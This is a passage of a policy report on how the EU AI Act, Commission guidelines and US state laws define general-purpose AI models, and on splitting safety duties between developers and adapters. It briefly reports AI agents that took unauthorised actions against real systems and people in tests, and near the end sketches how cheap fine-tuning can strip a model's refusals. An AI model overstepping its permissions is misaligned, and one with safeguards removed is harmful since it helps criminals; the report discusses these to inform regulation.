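In the last row, AI became hardly any safer, and people stopped reporting most incidents. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown because journalists lose interest in AI failures as they become routine. But greater public attention to AI leads people to report more. Companies that improve their monitoring also find more misuse. The number of lawsuits depends partly on which cases lawyers think they can win.

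The total number of incidents rises in every row of the table, so the two findings are compatible. Each use of AI can become safer while AI as a whole causes more harm. Similarly, total road deaths can rise while deaths per mile fall, if people drive much more. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot should care more about the rate, and a regulator deciding how much oversight the industry needs should care more about the total.

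Neither figure measures how severe the incidents were. Trout and colleagues think the worst cases are becoming more serious. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families were also suing AI companies over deaths. If severity rises faster than the incident rate falls, harm per use increases.

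Researchers also can't use incident counts to test whether small biases add up. Most people wouldn't notice if a chatbot made them slightly more sceptical of a tax, and nobody would report it. Researchers will need long experiments to detect this kind of harm.

The monthly user counts that Röttger and colleagues propose would make those records more useful. Suppose one model has 20 million users and 40 serious incidents in a year, and another has one million users and ten incidents. The second causes fewer incidents in total but five times as many per user. A regulator with only the incident reports would investigate the first model and might overlook the second.

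## How current laws define general-purpose models

The EU AI Act first separates general-purpose AI models from all others, then identifies those with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. Both steps depend mainly on capability. The Act also mentions repurposability and reach, but a lawyer could usually work out a model's status without knowing much about either.

### The EU definition, clause by clause

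Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by a mixture of conditions and descriptions:

| Wording | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "displays significant generality" | Capability, although the Act doesn't define generality |
| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Capability |
| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Repurposability, in a weak form |
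| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Nothing, since it rules out the method of release as a factor |
| "including where" the training uses large amounts of data and self-supervision | Nothing, since this is a typical feature and not a requirement |
| Except models in research, development or prototyping before release | Stage of development |

The integration clause is the only one about what other people can do with a model, and it is easy to meet. A closed model can be part of thousands of products even if nobody outside the company can fine-tune it. The definition doesn't consider how widely a model is used, so Mythos Preview could qualify with its 50 or so vetted organisations, provided Anthropic supplies at least one of them in the EU.

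The definition doesn't specify whether a model must perform its wide range of tasks as it stands or only after someone has adapted it. This makes it unclear whether the definition covers models like BERT, which could do very little without fine-tuning but a great deal with it. If the model must be competent before fine-tuning, the requirement tests only capability, and BERT fails. BERT arguably qualifies if competence after fine-tuning is enough, in which case the requirement also tests repurposability.

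The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain the law but are not binding, lean towards capability. Recital 97 names generality and the range of tasks as the key characteristics. It mentions that people may fine-tune these models into new ones, but does not make this part of the definition. Recital 98 treats size as a sign of generality, with a threshold of a billion parameters for models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they produce text, sound, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks. This recital comes closest to repurposability, since it concerns the tasks a model can accommodate as well as those it already performs.

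### The Commission's 10²³ guideline

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose AI models. It thought developers needed something simpler to check than the legal definition, and that nobody could precisely list the capabilities a model must have. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use an indicator. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video.

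Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The figure of 10²³ operations is meant to correspond to the one billion parameters in Recital 98. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the size of Qwen2.5-7B, reaches it after 2.2 trillion. The Commission had proposed a different value, but changed it after deciding that the example models below 10²³ were unrepresentative because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

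The Commission chose language output as a criterion because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because it believes no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, and it may use benchmarks in future.

Exceptions are possible in both directions. A model can miss the indicator and still be general-purpose, or meet it and not be. These examples from the guidelines all assume 10²⁴ FLOP of training:

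| Model | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcription | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Music generation from written prompts and lyrics | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Chess or video games | No | No |
| Weather or other physical systems | No | No |

The Commission, like Gutierrez and colleagues in 2022, judges generality by the number of tasks a model can do, not the number of sectors that use it. A transcription model does only one task, so it does not count as general-purpose, even if it takes notes for doctors, courts, newsrooms and call centres and millions of people depend on it. If the model regularly mistranscribed drug doses, it would endanger patients. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems may cover some of the products built on the model, but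 its developer would have none of the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models.

The guidelines also help with a problem in counting users. Röttger and colleagues would have counted each dated version of GPT-4o separately, which would let a developer spread its users across versions to stay below a threshold. The European Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as a single model. Pre-training is the main phase of training, which gives a model its general abilities. Copies that other people modify come under a different rule, which depends on how much training those people add.

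### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ presumption

A general-purpose AI model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it at least matches the most advanced models. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's indicator. The total includes compute that the developer uses before deployment to improve the model by fine-tuning it or producing synthetic data.

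Compute is convenient for this purpose because developers have to plan it. They must estimate the total before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

A developer can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model should not be in the upper tier. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees but the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again.

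The European Commission regards safeguards, such as training a model to refuse every dangerous request, as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The upper tier therefore depends on what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave.

Because the law compares models with the most advanced ones at the time, a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP should be easier to remove from the tier in 2026 than it would have been in 2023.

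The Act's thresholds can classify a model very differently from a direct test of capability. At the cut-off of 4.0 that Burden and colleagues discussed, neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3.1 405B would count as general-purpose. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the Act would presume that both belong in the tier above.

### How many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI has identified 33 models above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The newest on the list, such as Claude Opus 4 and the video generator Veo 3, date from the first half of 2025, so the number must now be higher. Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

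Many of the individual estimates are rough. Epoch AI classes only nine of the 33 as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where developers disclose too little, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. An official who relied on this estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission needs the developers' own figures, so developers must report their estimates to two significant figures and explain how they made them.

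A tier for the most advanced models makes little sense if it contains hundreds of them. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold or add others through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended many other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold and the definitions of general-purpose models and systemic risk unchanged.

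Until the figure rises, developers of models that have fallen well behind the best will have to argue for exemptions one model at a time. That may be tolerable for 33 models, but 300 would take up a lot of the Commission's time.

### Whether reach alone is enough

A general-purpose AI model below 10²⁵ FLOP can still enter the upper tier if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must take into account:

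| Criterion | What it tests |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Size, as a proxy for capability |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Proxy for capability |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | Proxy for capability |
| (d) Types of input and output, including biological sequences | Capability, and to some extent repurposability |
| (e) Benchmarks, including tasks done without more training, autonomy and access to tools | Capability |
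| (e) Also adaptability to new, distinct tasks | Repurposability |
| (f) Impact through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach, and loosely downstream breadth |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The Act's classification rules list adaptability as a separate criterion only here. The Act gives no threshold for it and no method for measuring it.

A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market. The Commission weighs this presumption with the other criteria when deciding whether the model belongs in the upper tier. The count treats a single accountant the same as a company whose app has a million customers. It also doesn't measure how widely a model's uses vary, since 10,000 businesses might use it for thousands of purposes or only one. Businesses that download open weights without registering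 aren't counted, so 10,000 European companies could be using Qwen2.5-7B without triggering the presumption.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the Commission could designate a model as posing systemic risk only because it is popular. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". On a strict reading, reach matters only for models that are already among the most capable. A popular but less capable model could then do great harm without legally posing a systemic risk. The Commission relies on the same words when it allows developers to disprove systemic risk by showing that a model lacks high-impact capabilities.

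The European Commission's *Recital 111* suggests instead that impact can place a model in the upper tier even without top-level capabilities. It covers models with high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Recital 110, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* also reproduces, describes systemic risk as growing with both capability and reach. Recitals can't override articles, but Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model whose "capabilities or an impact" are equivalent to those of the top models. If impact never counted without top-level capabilities, the words "or an impact" would add almost nothing, because any model with such capabilities is already in the upper tier.

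The argument from Article 51 seems the stronger of the two. The Commission's guidelines allow it to accept that a model lacks high-impact capabilities and still designate the same model later under Annex XIII. But if the Commission designated a model for popularity alone, the developer would have a respectable case in court. The Commission could defend its decision more easily if it began with a very popular model that was only slightly less capable than the best, and if it had reliable monthly user counts of the kind that Röttger and colleagues propose.

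### A protein model outside the category

ESM3 is a family of models for working with proteins, developed by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Biologists can use it to predict structures, work out what proteins do and design new ones, with little extra training of the model for each task. They can also build it into other software.

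Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU should regulate ESM3 in the upper tier because people could misuse it. But they conclude that under the current rules it doesn't appear to count as general-purpose at all. With one correction to the figures for compute, their analysis comes out like this:

| Test | ESM3's result |
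|---|---|
| Integration into other systems | Meets it |
| Wide range of distinct tasks | Unclear, since it has many tasks but all are in biology |
| At least a billion parameters (Recital 98) | Meets it, with 1.4, 7 or 98 billion |
| Similar to the typical example (Recital 99) | No, since it doesn't produce text, sound, images or video |
| More than 10²³ FLOP | Probably only the largest version |
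| Generates language, or images or video from text | No |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| Uses biological sequences (Annex XIII) | Yes, but this matters only for a general-purpose AI model |

The main obstacle to classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model is the language criterion. ESM3 learns from protein sequences, which are strings of letters, much as a language model learns from sentences, but the Commission's reasons for choosing language, such as its use in communication, apply only to human language. Qureshi and colleagues add that the guidelines exclude a model that can sing lyrics if music is all it does well, so a model with no human language is unlikely to qualify. ESM3 also resembles another excluded example, a model of physical systems.

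Qureshi and colleagues give a training compute of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion weights and is the only one the public can download, but that figure is almost certainly for the version with 98 billion weights. One pass through the 771 billion tokens of training data they report would take a model with 1.4 billion weights about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and even ten passes would take less than 10²³.

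This makes the gap in the law wider than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. The downloadable version fails both parts of the Commission's indicator. The largest version meets the compute part, but people can use it only through the developer's service, which has safety filters. Dropping only the language requirement, as Qureshi and colleagues propose, would bring in the largest version, which already has some controls, but still leave out the downloadable version, which has none.

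Annex XIII can't close the gap on its own, because the Commission reaches it only after deciding that a model is general-purpose. Its mention of biological sequences does suggest that lawmakers were thinking of models like ESM3, and it refers to the state of the art "for each modality", which would let the Commission compare a protein model with other protein models.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies, which the EU could combine:

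- The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the present law.
- It could revise its guidelines, for instance by adding a test for models that do many different tasks within one field.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can be a systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

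They consider designation the easiest option in the short term, but would want new guidelines to go with it. A test of generality within one field would have to be drafted carefully, because it might also cover weather models and other scientific tools that pose no comparable danger.

Researchers disagree about how much risk these tools add, and therefore about how much the gap matters. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that biological AI tools are very capable but unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and that there are few reliable models for assessing it. Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can increase risk by making several stages of an attack somewhat easier, even if it removes no single obstacle. They judged that ESM3 might help with four of seven stages. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and they accept that large practical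 barriers would remain.

If Peppin and colleagues are right, excluding ESM3 does little harm and saves its developer some paperwork. But the law excludes ESM3 because the model doesn't produce human language, not because anyone found it safe, so it would also exclude a much more dangerous protein model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the European Commission offered to work with developers, especially those that had signed its voluntary code of practice. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to fine them. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-7B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

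The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to Hannes Snellman. A complete list would let outsiders check which models meet the thresholds without estimating training compute from benchmark scores.

The exception for models in research and development is likely to cause disputes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). If a model did this before its release, the developer could argue that the model was not yet a general-purpose AI model and that the duties didn't apply.

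The Commission's guidelines support a broader view. They treat the main pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and say that developers in the upper tier should assess systemic risks from then on. Recital 97 also limits the exception to models whose sole purpose before release is research, development or prototyping. But the guidelines can't change the definition, and neither text settles how the law treats a model that causes damage in testing and never goes on sale.

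The July 2026 amendments addressed another harm by banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban does not use the category of general-purpose models. A provider breaks it if generating such images is the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

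This is a test of whether AI can be repurposed for only one kind of harm. It is hard to predict how a court would apply it to a model like Flux. The court might consider adding a LoRA of a particular woman a significant modification because it involves training, or an insignificant one because thousands of amateurs have done it. The ban also applies to AI systems rather than models, so it may be easier to enforce against an app than against a file of weights.

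### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, starts from a definition much like the one that Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2021. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Qwen2.5-7B easily meets this definition. SB 53 makes adaptability an explicit condition, whereas the European definition mentions only integration.

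This has little effect in practice, because the law's main duties concern frontier models. As Schwab and colleagues explain, those are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. On Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative. Even the largest version of ESM3 used only about a hundredth of the required compute.

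California's threshold is also more rigid. In the EU, 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a developer can challenge, and the Commission can designate models below it. In California, 10²⁶ is part of the definition of a frontier model, which therefore includes weak models above the threshold and excludes dangerous ones below it. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue partly reflects how many people pay for a company's products, so it is a crude measure of the company's reach, but not of any one model's.

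In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered models above 10²⁶ operations, as well as models distilled from them if the computing cost more than $5 million. Covering distilled models would have made it harder to escape the law by transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one, as DeepSeek did with its distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at large developers of frontier models.

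### Definitions in twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have to regulate models that companies elsewhere have built. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that deal with general-purpose AI or its risks, but only 42 define general-purpose AI or something equivalent.

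The survey breaks the definitions down into six features. Counting the jurisdictions where at least one definition includes each feature gives this ranking:

| Feature | Jurisdictions, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Training on vast amounts of unlabelled data | 13 |
| Ability to do a variety of tasks | 11 |
| Use as a foundation for other AI systems | 7 |
| Large scale | 5 |
| Advanced capability | 5 |
| High impact through reach and risk | 3 |

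The counts for France and Germany leave out the EU law that applies there. Only the EU's definitions cover all six features, partly because Schwab and colleagues drew on the EU AI Act in choosing the features, as they acknowledge.

The most common feature in these definitions is how developers make a model, which doesn't measure its capability or its uses. Only seven jurisdictions mention use as a foundation for other systems, the feature closest to repurposability, and even fewer mention reach. More than two-thirds of the 52 individual definitions don't mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Many define generative AI by the kind of content it produces, such as text or images. Such a definition could include a tool that only writes birthday poems but might exclude ESM3.

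In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that have a definition, a developer must judge whether its model fits a written description or produces a listed type of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and let the authorities designate models. South Korea also considers the context in which people use a model. None of its four definitions mentions a variety of tasks, so its rules target powerful and influential AI without requiring it to be general.

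Only five of the 20 binding instruments in the survey define general-purpose AI or an equivalent, compared with nearly half of the non-binding documents. The five are the EU AI Act, two instruments from South Korea, and one each from Australia and Brazil. The Australian standard covers internet services and the Brazilian resolution covers courts' own use of AI, so neither applies to model developers. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey has a binding rule that requires developers to evaluate their models.

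## Dividing duties between developers and adapters

A law that defines the right models still has to decide who must make them safe: the developer that trained a model or the adapters that build on it. A comparison with electricity supports both answers. Governments have separate rules for toasters and operating theatres because the current is neutral and nobody in 1885 could have listed everything it would power, which supports placing duties on adapters. But a surge can damage every appliance on the line, and appliance manufacturers can't repair the power station, which supports placing duties on developers.

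### The case for regulating uses

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, because a model usually lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email telling a customer that the bank details on an invoice have changed. The request could come from a supplier or a fraudster. If the developer trains the model to refuse, honest suppliers lose a useful tool and the fraudster writes the email by hand. The customer's bank can see that the account is new and in an unfamiliar name, so it has a much better chance than the developer of stopping the fraud.

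Rules about uses also apply no matter which model a company chooses, and officials who already oversee hospitals or banks can enforce them. In the incidents involving children described earlier, deployment failures outnumbered model failures by four to one.

Courts sometimes reason in the same way. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of their own system had elicited the content, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026).

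### The case for regulating the source

An adapter can't fix a model whose inner workings it can't see. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's website, describes a hypothetical start-up that builds a mental-health assistant on another company's model. After a routine update to the model, the assistant begins giving patients dubious advice that echoes what they want to hear. The start-up changed nothing and has no access to the weights, so it can only notice the problem, complain and perhaps switch to another model.

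Having every adapter look for the same flaw is also wasteful. If 2,000 companies each spend $20,000 on testing, the total is $40 million, and most still can't repair what they find. The developer could run the tests once and repair the model for everyone. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model implies that a developer left alone will probably do too little of this testing and repair.

Rules about how models are used are weakest against people who intend to do harm. A criminal adapting a model at home will ignore them, so the developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the harm.

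Each argument holds for different harms, which suggests giving duties to both developers and adapters. But each party reacts to the other's duties, and economists have begun to model these reactions.

### How developers and adapters share the work

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe a game between a developer and an adapter. It has three steps:

1. They agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
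2. The developer builds a general model, choosing how good to make it.
3. The adapter decides whether to use the model and how much to improve it for its own field.

If *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue, then

developer's profit = *δ* × revenue − cost of building the model

adapter's profit = (1 − *δ*) × revenue − cost of improving it

In the paper's example, the developer and the adapter agree to split revenue 80/20. The developer brings performance to 21 and the adapter raises it to 25. Revenue equals performance, so the developer receives 20 and the adapter 5, before costs.

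Solving the game starts with the last step, the adapter's investment. The adapter improves the model until a little more work would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue. The developer can predict this and chooses its own investment accordingly. Both can then work out what each possible revenue split would lead to.

A developer can earn less by demanding all the revenue than by sharing it with the adapter. Suppose improving performance by *x* costs the developer *x*² and the adapter half as much. If the developer takes all the revenue, the adapter does nothing, performance reaches 0.5 and the developer's profit is 0.25. If the developer takes two-thirds, each improves performance by a third, performance reaches 0.67 and the developer's profit rises to 0.33. Laufer and colleagues compare this revenue sharing to Apple's practice of letting outside developers sell iPhone apps and taking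 a share of the revenue.

With many possible fields, adapters respond in different ways:

| Would the unimproved model cover the adapter's fixed costs? | Would a small improvement pay for itself? | What the adapter does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Improves the model and sells it |
| Yes | No | Resells it as it is |
| No | Yes | Improves it if enough work would make it profitable, otherwise abstains |
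| No | No | Abstains |

A legal duty on adapters adds to their fixed costs, so it can drive some of them out of the market. Suppose a company resells a model to small law firms, keeps $100,000 a year after paying the developer, and spends $70,000 on support. A $40,000 compliance bill would exceed the remaining $30,000 and force the company to leave the market. That would be a good result if the product was dangerous, but a bad one if it was useful and safe.

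### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator to the game. In the simplest version, the two companies invest only in safety, a single number that starts at zero. Revenue equals the product's final safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the adapter's finished product, or both.

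With no rules, the companies split the revenue equally. The developer brings safety to 0.25, the adapter adds another 0.25, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current safety level, and sets no requirement for the developer. If the split stays equal, the developer can stop investing in safety. The adapter must then reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and staying is just worthwhile, with 0.245 in revenue against 0.240 in costs. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 because it no longer spends anything. Without the law, investing nothing would have lowered the developer's profit, because the adapter would have added only its usual 0.25 and revenue would have halved.

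The paper's own example lets the companies renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit. The developer then does half the work and takes 88% of the revenue, which leaves the adapter with no profit at all:

| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the finished product only | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
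| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished product | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A loss of 0.01 is small, but other weak rules reduce safety more. If the revenue split is fixed at half each, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes it profitable for the developer to stop investing. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce final safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on adapters will backfire.

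The last row of the table shows why companies might welcome rules on both the developer and the adapter. Safety doubles, and each company makes more money than with no rules. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because the adapter moves last. Once it had a model with a safety of 0.5, it would profit most by adding 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. The developer would expect this and invest less. With a legal minimum, the developer can rely on the adapter to add the full 0.5.

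Two rules can still reduce safety if the developer's is too weak. With an equal split, a minimum of 0.1 for the model and 0.49 for the product would let the developer cut its contribution from 0.25 to 0.1, and final safety would fall from 0.50 to 0.49. A strict rule on adapters alone can't lower the safety of products that stay on the market, provided its minimum is at or above the 0.50 that the companies would have reached without regulation. Adapters would bear most of the cost, though, and some may abstain. A regulator also can't easily know what the unregulated level would have been.

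### What the game leaves out

The backfiring result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, the companies in the simple game would provide none, and no rule could reduce safety further. Backfiring is therefore a realistic worry for medical software, whose buyers ask for evidence that it works, but much less of one for deepfake models, because the people they harm aren't the customers.

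In the game, an adapter can add safety but never remove it. Real adapters can also weaken a model's safeguards through further training, sometimes by accident. When they do, a minimum standard for the developer's model protects the public much less than it does in the game, especially if the weights are open.

The game also assumes that the developer takes a share of the adapter's revenue. Many adapters of open models pay the developer nothing, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Without a share of revenue, a developer in the game would invest nothing, yet Alibaba invests in its open Qwen models. Developers of open models have other incentives to invest, such as selling cloud services, and nobody knows how a rule on adapters would affect those incentives.

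Finally, the developer and the adapter can each take safety measures that the other can't. The developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data, for example, and a hospital that adapts the model can have a nurse check every dose. For harms like these, the law has little choice but to put the duty on the one that can guard against them.

The paper has no data on real companies, so it can't show how often rules backfire, but its warning still applies to the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models outside the upper tier have documentation and copyright duties, which set no minimum level of safety. The Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems fall mainly on the companies that supply them. This looks more like the second row of the table than the third. Whether developers will respond by doing less safety work is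 an empirical question. The documentation duties may help by making a decline easier for adapters to notice.

### Adopting AI at different speeds

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider when each sector should adopt a new technology. In their model, the technology raises productivity in many sectors but may be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. Some sectors may be unable to switch back after a disaster.

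A simplified example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, there is a 30% chance each year that a disaster reveals this. Using the technology is worth $1 billion a year to each sector, but the damage from a disaster differs:

| Sector | Damage if it is using the technology | Expected damage in the first year | When it should adopt |
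|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | $5 billion | $0.3 billion | At once |
| Banking | $40 billion | $2.4 billion | After three years without a disaster |
| Hospitals | $150 billion | $9 billion | After seven years without a disaster |

Each year without an incident is evidence that the technology is safe. After three such years, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen from 20% to 7.9%, and the expected damage in banking is just under $1 billion a year. After seven, the chance is 2%, which is low enough for hospitals.

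Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path of adoption is gradual, typically slow at first and then faster. Companies that don't bear the full cost of a disaster will adopt too early. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. In the example, a flat charge low enough to let marketing adopt at once would also let hospitals adopt at once if they ignored the damage to others.

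Their most surprising result is that if a technology's possible damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. There is more to lose from committing to it before learning whether it is safe.

This is a strong argument for regulating uses, but it works less well for foundation models than for factory machines. A doctor can paste a patient's notes into a general chatbot that officials approved for office work, so the boundary between sectors is hard to enforce. Ten years of use in marketing without incident would also be little evidence that a model gets drug doses right. And delaying adoption by hospitals doesn't stop criminals from misusing a model, since they don't belong to a regulated sector.

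### The one-third rule

All of these proposals depend on knowing who the developer is. But if an adapter changes a model enough, the law may treat the result as a new model and the adapter as its developer.

The AI Act doesn't specify how much an adapter must change a model to become responsible for the result as a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the indicator is training compute. The adapter becomes responsible if modifying the original model takes more than a third of the compute used to train it.

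One of the guidelines' unnamed examples is a language model with 1.54 billion weights, trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took

6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of that is 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. If the adapter trains all the weights, it would have to use six trillion tokens. The table compares this with Llama 3.1 405B, using Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute and assuming chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $3 an hour:

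| | Model with 1.54 billion weights | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| One third of it | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tokens needed to reach one third | 6 trillion | 5.2 trillion |
| Cost of renting chips | About $115,000 | About $26 million |

The ten-million-token fine-tuning project described at the start would fall short by a factor of more than 500,000 in both cases. An adapter of Llama 3.1 405B would have to use more compute than the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

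An earlier draft was much stricter. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives its threshold as about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, regardless of the original model's size. Training Llama 3.1 405B on only 1.2 billion more tokens would have crossed that threshold, compared with about 320 billion for the small model. The Commission justifies a relative threshold by arguing that the same training job takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat adapters unequally.

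If an adapter can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model in the upper tier and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. For Llama 3.1 405B, this substitute is about a quarter of the figure in the table, so an adapter who could estimate the compute would face a looser rule than one who couldn't.

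An adapter that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model was in the upper tier, the adapter also takes on that tier's duties, including notifying the Commission. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the rule doesn't apply to later training by the original developer.

The Commission accepts that few modifications exceed the compute threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule's advantages are that adapters can work out their compute from their bills and hobbyists can upload a LoRA without hiring a lawyer first.

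But the rule measures the compute used to modify a model, and a harmful change can take very little. Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, all of them helpful answers to requests that the original refuses. This takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold. One chip could do that much computation in less than an hour, although the model needs many chips to fit in memory. If the training succeeds, the new version may be just as capable as the original and far more likely to help a criminal, yet under the indicator the person who made it isn't the provider of a new model.

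The Commission's reasoning seems to leave this risk with the original developer. The Commission says a developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change systemic risk, which implies that the developer should consider smaller modifications. For an open-weight model, that would mean testing before release how easily someone could remove the safeguards with further training.

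The rule could also catch trivial changes. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no computing, but the guidelines count the compute used to train all the merged models towards the new model's cumulative compute. If the Commission applied the same method to modifications, merging two models of similar size would exceed the threshold.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

A more direct approach is to test whether the modified model behaves differently. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider how to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another outside study for the Joint Research Centre. The Centre says this series of studies informed the Commission's guidelines, although the guidelines use compute as the test.

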